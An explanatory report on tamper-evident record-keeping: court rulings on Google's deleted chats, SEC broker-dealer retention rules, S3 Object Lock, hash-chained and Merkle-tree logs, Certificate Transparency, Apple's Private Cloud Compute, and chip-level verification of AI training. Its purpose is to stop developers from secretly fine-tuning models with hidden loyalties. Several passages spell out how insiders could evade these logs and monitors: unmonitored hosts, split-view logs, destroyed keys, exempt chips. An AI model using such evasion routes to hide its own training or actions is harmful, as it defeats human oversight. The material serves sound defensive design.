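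Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the search case in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The government had asked him to presume that the lost chats were unfavorable to Google, a request he addressed in three pages of a 286-page decision, according to *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024), a summary by the law firm BakerHostetler. He declined to impose a sanction because the government had proved its case without the chats, according to Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold* (2024). But he warned Google about its conduct. He also criticized a company program called "communicate with care", under which employees added lawyers to their messages, PYMNTS reported. Google denies that it mishandled evidence.

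Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in April 2025, when she ruled that Google had also monopolized parts of the market for online advertising technology. She wrote that Google's handling of evidence might well deserve a sanction, but she did not impose one because the surviving documents were enough to decide the case. Besides complaining about the default, the plaintiffs alleged in filings collected in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* that Google waited months or even years too long to put many employees under a hold.

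Mehta and Brinkema were deciding who should win a lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask whether the missing chats would have changed the result. But that test is a weak way to protect records. A company that deletes evidence may face little penalty if enough survives to prove the case against it. If the deletion is more thorough, the other side may never learn enough to sue. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge must find that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information before telling a jury to presume that it was unfavorable to the company.

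Google is also a leading AI developer, although none of these cases concerned its training records. A similar deletion default for training logs would be harder to challenge in court, because nobody would sue over a training job they didn't know about. The duty to preserve the job's log might not arise until long after a 30-day retention period had ended.

### A retention period that executives cannot shorten

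SEC Rule 17a-4, which appears in full in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires broker-dealers to keep their records whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. They must keep communications for three years, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. An executive who set a firm's business chats to disappear after 24 hours would break the rule on the first day, even if the chats contained nothing improper.

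From 1997, paragraph (f) of the rule required firms to keep electronic records in write-once storage. Many firms then maintained an archive purely for regulators, separate from their business systems. In October 2022 the SEC adopted amendments that let firms choose between write-once storage and a full audit trail (Federal Register, 2022).

A firm that chooses the audit trail can keep its records in an editable system, but the system must keep a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, identify who made each one where applicable, and hold enough information to recreate the original. Suppose an employee changes the price in an order from $52 to $50. Write-once storage would keep the $52 version and accept the change only as a new record. With an audit trail, the order would show $50, but an examiner could look up the old price, the time of the change and the employee's name.

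The two methods should be about equally good at exposing that employee. Write-once storage offers better protection against a privileged administrator, because the storage system blocks changes to the record. An audit trail is more software that somebody has to administer, and a person with full rights over both the records and the trail might be able to change them together. That would be illegal, but an examiner might not be able to detect it unless someone outside the firm held a fingerprint of the trail. The rule does not require a firm to give anyone that fingerprint.

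The rule also deals with a firm that has the records but will not hand them over. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules* explains that, before the amendments, each broker-dealer using electronic storage had to hire a third party with access to the archive, who would give regulators the records if the firm did not or could not. The third party promised this in a written undertaking. Firms disliked the arrangement, partly because an outsider with access to every record is a security risk.

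A firm may now have one of its own executives sign the undertaking instead. This designated executive officer must be a senior manager who can provide the records personally or through a specialist who reports to them. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, the officer may appoint up to three specialists to help. ACA Global's *Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* notes that the amendments also no longer require a firm to notify the body that examines it before the firm starts using an electronic recordkeeping system.

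The third party was useful mainly when a firm's own management would not cooperate. An executive of the same firm is a poor substitute in that situation, because they work for the chief executive, who can replace them. The executive's undertaking does give the regulator a named person to call, and that person may hesitate to break a signed promise for the chief executive's convenience.

The rule still allows some outside access to records. A company that holds a broker-dealer's records, such as a cloud provider, must file its own undertaking with the SEC. The 2022 amendments added an alternative version for cloud services, whose customers can usually reach their records without the provider's help. The industry wants to abolish this requirement. SIFMA (2025), the main trade association for US securities firms, told the SEC that some cloud providers refuse to sign, and that the SEC has rarely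 if ever used an undertaking to get a firm's records. Even if that is true, the requirement may discourage executives from withholding records, since the SEC could go to the provider, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Rule 17a-4 therefore stops a broker-dealer's leaders from choosing when to delete records. They still choose who administers the archive and which phones and programs send messages to it. They can also name a colleague to answer for the archive to the regulator. No comparable US rule appears to set how long an AI developer must keep its training job logs.

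### Amazon's Object Lock

Write-once storage used to mean optical disks that a laser could mark only once. Firms can now rent it through Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's widely used cloud storage service, S3. According to Amazon's technical guide, *Locking objects with Object Lock*, an outside consultancy has assessed the feature for use under Rule 17a-4.

The customer chooses one of two modes for each lock. Governance mode stops most users from deleting locked records but lets the customer exempt some. Compliance mode has no exemptions, even for the root user. The customer can also place a legal hold, which has no end date and works independently of either mode.

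| Type of lock | Who can lengthen it | Who can shorten or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with permission to set retention | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Anyone with permission to set retention | Nobody |
| Legal hold | Not applicable, as it has no end date | Anyone with permission to place or remove holds |

Governance mode works well against accidents and ordinary staff. It restrains a privileged administrator only if someone else controls the bypass permission, and the root user can normally grant that permission to anyone. A program must explicitly request an override of the lock, but Amazon's web console includes that request by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked record by clicking "delete".

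A legal hold is weaker than its name suggests, because any user with the relevant permission can remove it at any time. It works only if those users leave it in place. A hold is useful when a company doesn't know how long it will need a file, for example during an audit. To bind its own administrators, the company would also have to use compliance mode.

If an AI developer kept its training log in compliance mode with a three-year retention period, neither an administrator nor the chief executive could shorten that period for entries already stored, no matter how many people approved the change.

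But each lock lasts only for the period set when the file arrived. A company can set a default period for a bucket, the container that holds the files. A setting on an individual file overrides that default, so an administrator who controlled the program that writes the log could lock each new file for only one day. Amazon lets customers prevent this by setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy, but the company would have to stop the same administrator from changing that policy.

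An administrator can also make a locked file appear deleted. When S3 receives a simple delete request, it reports success and adds a marker that hides the file from ordinary listings. The locked version remains, and an investigator who knows to ask for earlier versions will find it. Encryption is a more serious problem because, if the company encrypted the log with a key it manages itself, someone could destroy the key and leave the locked files intact but unreadable.

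Amazon's guide says that a file in compliance mode can be deleted before its retention period ends by closing the whole account. Amazon normally allows 90 days to reopen a closed account and then erases its contents. A company is unlikely to close an account that also runs its products, because doing so would be ruinous. But companies often keep their logs in a separate account so that administrators of the main systems cannot reach them. This protects the logs from those administrators, but it also means that the company's leaders could close the log account without interrupting anything else.

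A developer could prevent this by having an outside auditor own the storage account and giving itself permission only to add files. No executive at the developer could then close the account or destroy its keys, and the auditor would notice if files stopped arriving. Write-once storage in the developer's own data center would not give the same protection, because the developer's leaders would control the building and could have the disks removed.

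Cost is a weak reason to refuse. If a cluster produced one terabyte of logs a day and storage cost $20 per terabyte per month, three years of logs, about 1,095 terabytes, would cost roughly $22,000 a month to store. That is tiny compared with the cost of running a large cluster. A log that covered only job starts and access to weights would be far smaller.

Mistakes are a better reason for caution. If a password or someone's private data gets into a file in compliance mode, the company cannot remove it until the lock expires, even if a privacy law requires it to. Amazon suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first. A developer could also keep sensitive content, such as the text of conversations, out of the locked log and record only the facts an investigator would need to identify a job and the person who started it.

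### Business on personal phones

Wall Street firms lost a large part of their records despite having write-once archives, because for years bankers and traders discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, which sent nothing to the archives. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications. The SEC found that the practice ran at JPMorgan's broker-dealer from at least 2018 to late 2020, and that the managing directors and senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rules took part. When the SEC asked the firm for documents in other investigations, the firm often did not search those phones. Dodd Frank Update reported the same pattern, including among some senior leaders, at 16 firms that the SEC later fined together.

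A personal phone used in this way leaves a gap in a firm's records, much as an unmonitored host leaves a gap in a system's logs. A firm that kept all its email in compliance mode for ten years would still have no record of a deal that two people arranged on WhatsApp.

Most of these employees were probably just answering clients who had texted them, not hiding a crime. But because so many bankers used WhatsApp for ordinary business, someone with something to hide could use it without standing out. Supervisors who also texted clients this way could not credibly object.

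A large training job is harder to hide than a phone because it needs much scarcer equipment, and researchers have proposed ways to look for hidden computing work in the hardware itself. A small fine-tuning job on a few unenrolled machines is closer to the bankers' case. As on Wall Street, managers might tolerate such machines because they make work faster, and someone with a worse motive could then use them.

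An examiner can sometimes detect missing records from the ones that exist. A message leaves a copy on the other person's phone, and people refer in archived emails to conversations they had elsewhere. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that examines most US broker-dealers, has told firms to treat such references as a warning sign. Similarly, if a job in a training log starts from a version of the weights that no recorded job produced, somebody has probably trained a model without recording it.

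### The penalties and the SEC's change of mind

JPMorgan paid the first large penalty in December 2021. The amount, $200 million according to Finance Magnates, was about a day and a half of the bank's profit that year. Sixteen firms paid a combined $1.1 billion in 2022, and 26 more paid $393 million in August 2024. In one of the last rounds, firms paid $63.1 million, according to AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*, and admitted the facts.

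The SEC brought 95 such actions from its 2022 fiscal year onward and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to its enforcement review for the 2025 fiscal year (SEC, 2026). That is an average of about $24 million per action. One action can cover several related companies, and in late 2024 the agency said it had charged more than 100 firms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives trading, separately collected more than $1 billion from many of the same banks.

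The SEC gave these totals while criticizing its own earlier cases. Its review, published in April 2026 under Paul Atkins, chairman since April 2025, described the cases as a misallocation of resources based on a misreading of securities law and said they had "identified no direct investor harm". Enforcement had already slowed considerably by then. AltsWire reported that Atkins had called the agency's earlier approach "not the way a regulator should act".

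The argument about harm has some force. Firms collected samples of messages from employees' phones during the investigations, so regulators saw some of what the archives had missed, and the resulting cases were mostly about missing records rather than fraud. But a sample taken after an investigation has begun is unlikely to include messages that a careful wrongdoer deleted. Regulators require firms to keep records partly so that someone can look for harm later. If they penalize missing records only after proving what those records contained, people who delete incriminating messages have little reason to fear a penalty.

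The rule is still in force, and FINRA can enforce it as well as the SEC. Sean Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, told accountants in August that FINRA had not changed its focus. But the text of the rule may change. The SEC's July 2026 agenda included proposals to clarify which messages broker-dealers and investment advisers must keep, with a target date of October, according to *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) by the law firm Proskauer. The firm warns that practitioners put little faith in such dates, and the SEC does not appear to have issued either proposal by early December.

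Broker-dealers must preserve communications relating to the firm's "business as such", and SIFMA wants the scope of that requirement narrowed. A clearer, narrower definition could spare firms from archiving lunch plans, but it would also give employees more room to argue that a missing message was never a required record. A rule on training logs would raise the same problem. If it covered only training runs above a certain size, a developer's leaders could lawfully leave a small fine-tuning job out of the log, and a small job may be enough to give a model a secret loyalty.

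## Logs that outsiders can check: web certificates and Apple's AI servers

A broker-dealer does not have to give anyone outside the firm a fingerprint of its audit trail, so an administrator might be able to rewrite the trail unnoticed. Cryptographers have designed logs for this problem since the 1990s, and two very large systems now use their methods. Certificate Transparency records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps a public record of the software on the servers that handle some of its AI requests.

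### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function, written H, turns any data into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is a word or a book. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) describes such a code as a commitment, because someone who publishes the hash of a file cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

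In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)

The symbol || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. Suppose a training cluster logs three events, and an administrator named Lee later wants to hide the second. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original log | Code | Rewritten log | Code |
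|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kim starts job 12 | 7c1e | Kim starts job 12 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Lee copies the weights | a90b | Lee checks disk space | 35d2 |
| 3 | Job 12 ends | e44f | Job 12 ends | 0b86 |

If Lee changed only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputed the chain would find that the codes no longer matched. So Lee also recomputes the codes for entries 2 and 3, which is easy because the function H is public. The new chain is as valid as the old one, and only someone who noted the code e44f before the rewrite can tell that the log has changed.

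Lee could also delete the end of the log. Without entry 3, the chain ends at a90b, and every remaining code is still correct. An outsider therefore needs the number of entries as well as the latest code.

BioFirewall, a program that screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes, keeps a hash-chained log. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge in *BioFirewall* that in the current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. The chain can therefore reveal accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by that administrator. They recommend publishing the log's latest hash somewhere that a second party controls.

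### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key can make the rewrite harder. If each code depends on the key, Lee cannot recompute the chain without it. But the machine needs the key to write new entries, so an administrator with root access can read the key there.

Bellare and Yee (2001), who first wrote about the idea in 1997, have the machine replace its key regularly and erase the old one. In a scheme from 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, change the key after every entry:

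1. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret starting key, A_0.
2. When the machine writes entry j, it computes the entry's chain code, then adds a tag that depends on that code and on the current key, A_j.
3. The machine computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Anyone who has A_j can compute A_{j+1}, but cannot use it to recover A_{j-1}. An intruder who takes over the machine just after entry 500 finds only A_501, and so can delete old entries but cannot write convincing replacements. The trusted computer can derive every key from A_0, so it will detect the tampering the next time it checks the log.

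The scheme does not protect entries written after the takeover, when, Schneier and Kelsey write, the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write." Cryptography also cannot stop anyone from deleting a log, though it can reveal the deletion. To prevent deletion, a company needs write-once storage or a simpler substitute. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record.

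These limits matter more with an administrator than with an outside intruder, because an administrator usually has root access before logging starts. An administrator who plans ahead can set the machine to save each key instead of erasing it, then forge any entry later. Evolving keys do work against an administrator who copies the weights and only later decides to hide it.

Schneier and Kelsey were designing for machines that are often out of contact, such as electronic wallets. They say a machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer can send each entry there immediately, which is how AI developers' central logs already work. The more important decision for a developer is therefore who owns the trusted computer. Its owner knows A_0 and could forge the entire log, so a trusted computer in the developer's own security department gives no protection against the company's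 executives.

In an extension of the scheme, two machines exchange their latest chain codes and each writes the other's into its own log, so anyone who rewrites one log must also rewrite the other. A developer's leaders control all of its machines and could order both rewrites, so the extension would restrain them only if some of the machines belonged to someone else, such as a university or a regulator.

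### Checking one entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check. According to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, the operator might have to send 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events. The log they built in 2009 needed only 3 kilobytes because it used a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle had described in his 1979 thesis.

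A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one is left. For a log with four entries, a, b, c and d, the operator computes

h_ab = H(h_a || h_b) and h_cd = H(h_c || h_d)

and then the root:

root = H(h_ab || h_cd)

Here h_a is the hash of entry a, and so on. The root is a fingerprint of the whole log.

Suppose an auditor holds only the root and wants to confirm that entry c, the start of a training job, is in the log. The operator sends c, h_d and h_ab. The auditor hashes c, combines the result with h_d to get h_cd, and then combines h_ab with h_cd. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, c is in the log. Together, h_d and h_ab are called an inclusion proof.

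Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the four-entry log gains two more entries, e and f, so that its new root is

new root = H(old root || h_ef)

The operator sends h_ef, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but by the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the proof for a million-entry log never needs more than 21.

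An outside party can therefore check an AI developer's log without storing or reading it. Storing one root an hour for a year takes about 280 kilobytes, and the roots reveal nothing about the developer's research. Crosby and Wallach also describe a version in which the operator deletes old entries under an agreed rule and proves that it deleted nothing else. A developer could use this version to enforce a retention period that its executives cannot secretly shorten.

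Someone still has to request the proofs, because "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected," as Crosby and Wallach write. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. The company must also send the roots to outsiders often, since an administrator can still rewrite anything added after the last root was sent.

Publishing roots is cheap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions that puts a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In the paper's tests, the log detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different histories. The paper recommends a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. A developer and its regulator could agree on one, so a simpler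 arrangement should be enough for them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a "non-goal", and none of the methods described so far provides it. If Lee starts a job on an unmonitored host, the log will have no record of the job, but all the proofs for the log will still be correct.

### The certificates DigiNotar could not account for

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, signed by an authority, that ties a cryptographic key to that name. In 2011 browsers generally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted, so someone who broke into one small authority could impersonate Google.

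An intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. The company noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the breach. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

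The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and reported in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) that the intruder had full administrative rights on all eight servers that managed certificates. Those servers generally stored their own logs, and someone had tampered with those logs. The investigators could still learn something from suspicious entries, but they could conclude nothing from their absence. They identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because they also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records.

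The investigators had one other way to limit the damage, which was to rule out any key that had been inactive throughout the break-in. Signing a certificate required a private key that DigiNotar kept in a separate secure device, and the intruder could not have used a key unless staff had activated it with a smartcard. One card had reportedly been in a vault the whole time, but DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had used the others.

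Nobody could rule out further false certificates, so industry standards required the affected authorities to revoke every certificate they had issued, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt that September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. A trustworthy list of the false certificates might have allowed the genuine ones to remain valid, even if the company still failed.

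As at the labor board, some of the best evidence came from a system built for another purpose. Browsers often check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. Fox-IT found that such checks on the false Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The false certificate became known on August 28, after Google's Chrome browser warned a Gmail user in Iran about it. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. The intruder could alter DigiNotar's logs but had no control over that list.

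### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google's engineers began to develop Certificate Transparency after the breach. It uses public logs, built as Merkle trees and run by several organizations. A certificate now normally takes this route:

1. The certificate authority submits the certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period.
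3. The website presents the certificate to browsers together with timestamps from more than one log.
4. The browser refuses the connection, or shows a warning, if the timestamps are missing.
5. Anyone can read the logs, and the owner of a website can watch them for certificates in its name.

Laurie and colleagues intended the fourth step to make certificate authorities log every certificate they issue, because browsers would refuse unlogged ones. Chrome and Apple's Safari have required new certificates to be logged since 2018, and Firefox's desktop version has done so since 2025.

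Under these rules, DigiNotar's intruder could have submitted the false Google certificate to the logs, which would have exposed it to Google, or used it without a timestamp, in which case browsers would have rejected it. Wiping DigiNotar's servers would not have helped, because the public logs ran on other organizations' machines.

Google has used the logs to show that a certificate authority's audit of itself was incomplete. In September 2015 Google found certificates for its own domain that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued them as tests. In its first audit, Symantec counted 23 such test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then found another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains in a second audit. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued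 from June 2016.

Google could impose that requirement because it controlled Chrome, and websites have little use for a certificate that Chrome rejects. Symantec's executives could not overrule Google, although they could have overruled their own auditors.

An authority can still issue a false certificate, and the system relies on someone noticing. Google checks the logs for certificates in its own name, but the owner of a small shop's website may never look. Detection can also be delayed. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can be in use but unavailable for inspection for up to twice the time a log has to add it, which is two days if the log has 24 hours.

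### A log with two versions

A dishonest log operator can get around the proofs by keeping two trees. The victim's browser gets proofs from a tree that contains the false certificate, while everyone else sees a tree without it. Both trees have valid roots and can grow consistently for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their standard does not solve this, so users must trust each log to some extent.

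An AI developer could do the same with a training log, showing its board one version and a regulator another, each with a complete set of valid proofs.

Cox points out that the operator has to keep up the deception indefinitely. Once someone has seen a root from the false tree, every later root they receive must be consistent with it. If that person ever compares roots with someone who was shown the real tree, they will find the conflict, and the operator's signatures on both roots will prove who was responsible. Researchers call comparing roots this way gossip.

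Independent parties called witnesses make the comparison routine. Each witness remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is correct. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Sigsum, a public logging system for signatures on software and other data, works this way.

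Suppose there are five witnesses and users insist on four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so an operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots signed. If a developer appointed all five, its executives might be able to recruit three. That would be much harder if the witnesses were, say, a regulator, an insurer, a university, a rival company and a foreign standards body.

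Witnesses don't need to read the log, so they could not leak a developer's research, and their work would take a small computer a fraction of a second. For the same reason, they would not notice if a training job was missing from the log.

Certificate Transparency has other defenses. Browsers require timestamps from several logs, so an authority that plans to hide a certificate needs more than one log operator to cooperate. Apple also does not accept logs for use on its devices if they present conflicting versions of their trees.

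### Apple's servers and the phones that check them

Apple's phones run small AI models on the device and send harder requests to larger models on Private Cloud Compute, a server system the company announced in 2024. Apple promised that nobody other than the user, not even its own administrators, could read those requests. Apple's announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains that outsiders generally cannot check whether an ordinary cloud service keeps a promise not to log certain data. A software update might start logging the data by accident, or an administrator might copy it while fixing an outage.

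Apple's solution was to leave out the tools that an administrator would need. The servers have no remote command-line shell, debugging tools, or general-purpose logging system. They can send out only the kinds of record that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. In a 2025 talk summarized by AI Engineer, Mortensen describes this as removing prohibited capabilities rather than just forbidding their use.

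A phone checks that a server is running this software before it sends anything:

1. Apple publishes a measurement of each version of the server software, meaning a hash of its code, in a public append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed for that machine, and nobody can add code while it is running.
3. The server provides an attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about what software it is running.
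4. The phone looks for the attested measurement in the public log. If it is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.

If an Apple administrator managed to install altered software on a server, no phone would send that server readable data. To put the change into use, Apple would have to add the altered software to the public log.

Apple uses attestation to prove that its servers do not keep records of users' data. An AI developer could use the same method to prove the opposite, that its training machines do keep records. A machine could attest that it was running the standard software, including the logging agent, and an administrator who removed the agent would change the measurement. But each attestation covers only the machine that produced it. An unmonitored host would produce none, and an auditor who did not know about the host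 would have no reason to ask for one.

### How far Apple's own leaders are bound

Apple's executives have more options than its administrators. They could order engineers to write a version of the server software that copied certain requests, then sign it and add its measurement to the log as usual, and phones would accept it. Apple has promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out, so outside researchers might not see the code for up to three months. They could then compare it with the measurement, which Apple could not remove from the log without detection. Executives who expected to be caught after three months might not give the order, but the system would not prevent it.

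Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking, designs the servers' chips and certifies the servers, so users depend on Apple for most of the evidence about the company. However, an outside observer monitors the inspection of the servers, and another company runs a relay that hides where requests come from, which makes it hard to single out one person's data.

In *PCC* (2024), a review done before the launch, the security company Trail of Bits called the design "far better than many other existing designs", though not flawless. Since 2021 its researchers have published attacks on the software that runs AI models, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. Measuring only the program would not reveal such a swap. Apple says it protects the model files in the same way as the code. A developer attesting to its training jobs would likewise need to measure the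 data and the starting weights, because a standard training program can implant a secret loyalty if given the right examples.

In October 2024 Apple made it easier for outsiders to look for faults. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can run a nearly identical copy of the server software and check that the public log is consistent. Apple also released part of the source code, including the program that filters the logs leaving each server. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. Researchers can study the published software on their own machines, but they still depend on the attestation hardware for evidence that the data center is running the same software.

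Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced its own, Private AI Compute, that November. In 2026 Apple extended its system to Google's data centers, which use processors from Intel and Nvidia. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only, verifiable, public-style ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the components most useful to a data thief, the attestation also depends on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so breaking one supplier's security would not be enough. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

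The second supplier is a sensible precaution, because people with physical access to a machine can sometimes fake its attestations. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret attestation keys from some Intel servers. Google controls its data centers and Apple controls the software, so neither company could easily fake attestations alone. An AI developer that attests to training jobs in its own building has access to both the machines and the software.

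### Nobody is waiting for a secret model

Certificate Transparency and Private Cloud Compute come close to logging every item that matters for their purposes, because they make unlogged items useless. An impostor needs browsers to accept its certificate, and a server meant to collect people's requests needs their phones to send them. Those browsers and phones are outside the operator's data center, and they check the log first. DigiNotar could have issued thousands of unlogged certificates without any browser noticing if it never used them, but they would have deceived nobody.

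A model from an unlogged training job works just as well as one from a logged job. Google's scheduler will not start an unapproved program, but Google's executives control the scheduler. A chief executive who had engineers secretly fine-tune a model for use inside the company would need electricity, chips, data and the original weights. The developer may already have all of these, and no outside party would have to accept the model for it to work.

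A developer's customers could become such a party for the models it sells. Each entry in the training log would include the fingerprints of a job's input and output weights. A government buying a model could then demand inclusion proofs linking the delivered weights, job by job, back to the start of training. If someone had secretly fine-tuned the model just before delivery, its fingerprint would match no entry, and the buyer could refuse it. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, the buyer would also need attestation that the servers were using those weights.

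An executive could respond by logging the job under a false description, such as routine safety training. Google spotted the Symantec certificates because it knew which certificates it had requested, but an outsider reading a training log has no comparable list of expected jobs. The outsider would have to inspect the training data to learn what a job had taught the model. A falsely described job is still better than an unlogged one, because an investigator would know which data to ask for and could prove that the description was false.

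Buyers never receive a developer's internal models, so they cannot refuse them. For these models, the developer could encrypt the weights and give part of the key to an outside custodian, who would release it only to machines that attest to running the logging agent. This would stop an administrator, and even a chief executive, from starting an unrecorded job with those weights, as long as no unencrypted copy existed. It would not stop a developer from training a new model from scratch or starting with another company's freely available weights. To catch those jobs, the outside party would have to look for the computing work itself.

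## Proposals to record training at the chip and data-center level

Training leaves traces outside any log. Someone has to buy or rent the chips, which hold the model's weights in memory, draw electricity and exchange data during training. Researchers have proposed using these traces to detect training that a developer has not declared. Most of these researchers had treaties between states in mind, so they assumed that an entire government might be cheating. The leaders of an AI company have fewer resources than a government, but they may also need to hide far less computing. Eight chips in one unmonitored host might be enough for a small fine-tuning job.

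### Shavit's protocol

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a protocol for checking whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips to break rules on training. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) The protocol has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly halts the chip and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The firmware stores a hash of the copy where nothing else can overwrite it, and the developer keeps the copy.
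2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training job, with the data in order, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of who owns every chip. They check each one's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors test it on a small cluster that both sides trust, where they can also examine the data without taking it away.

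The moments are random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

An administrator with root access can stop a logging agent. If the protocol worked as intended, however, the administrator could not replace the chip's firmware, because the chip would accept only versions signed by its manufacturer. The developer's chief executive could not order the manufacturer to sign a version that recorded nothing, so the protocol would constrain the developer as well.

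Rerunning a whole job would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would rerun only parts of it. Suppose a fine-tuning job took 1,000 steps and the developer saved the weights every 100. An inspector could load the weights from step 300, repeat the next 100 steps with the recorded data, and compare the result with the weights saved at step 400. The two would differ slightly, because chips do not repeat long calculations exactly. If the developer had doctored one of the ten segments, an inspector who reran two at random would have a one-in-five chance of choosing it.

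Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a proven way to reject a faked transcript. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier method, proof of learning. A developer would find faking easier than those researchers did, because it knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more computing on the fake than on the training run itself. The inspectors' main advantage is that the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests they will use.

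The protocol also needs chips with secure firmware, which many older chips lack. Some chips would have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit would like to exempt some for small-scale research too. An executive who wanted to hide a fine-tuning job could run it on those exempt chips.

Shavit does not try to cover small-scale training. But an inspector cannot tell from a fragment of weights how large a job produced it, so the developer would have to keep transcripts for every job on the sampled chips. Inspectors could therefore also catch a small secret job if they happened to check a chip that had recorded it.

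### How many chips to check

Suppose that N chips are on the inspectors' list and k of them worked on a hidden job. If inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they miss all k is approximately

(1 − n/N)^k

With 1,000 hidden-job chips among 100,000, checking 300 leaves a chance of 0.997^1000, or about 5%, of missing them all. The inspectors would find at least one with 95% probability. Smaller jobs need far more checks for the same result:

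| Chips in the hidden job | Chips to check out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 64 | About 4,600 |
| 8 | About 31,000 |

Inspectors can find a large job by checking a small sample, but they would have to check nearly a third of the data center to find a job that fits in a single server.

These figures assume that every chip in the hidden job still holds evidence of it. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. A chip that worked on a job for two days would have only an 18% chance of recording it, so for a 64-chip job the inspectors would have to check about 25,000 chips instead of 4,600. More frequent snapshots would raise that chance, but each one halts the chip and may delay all the others in the same training run.

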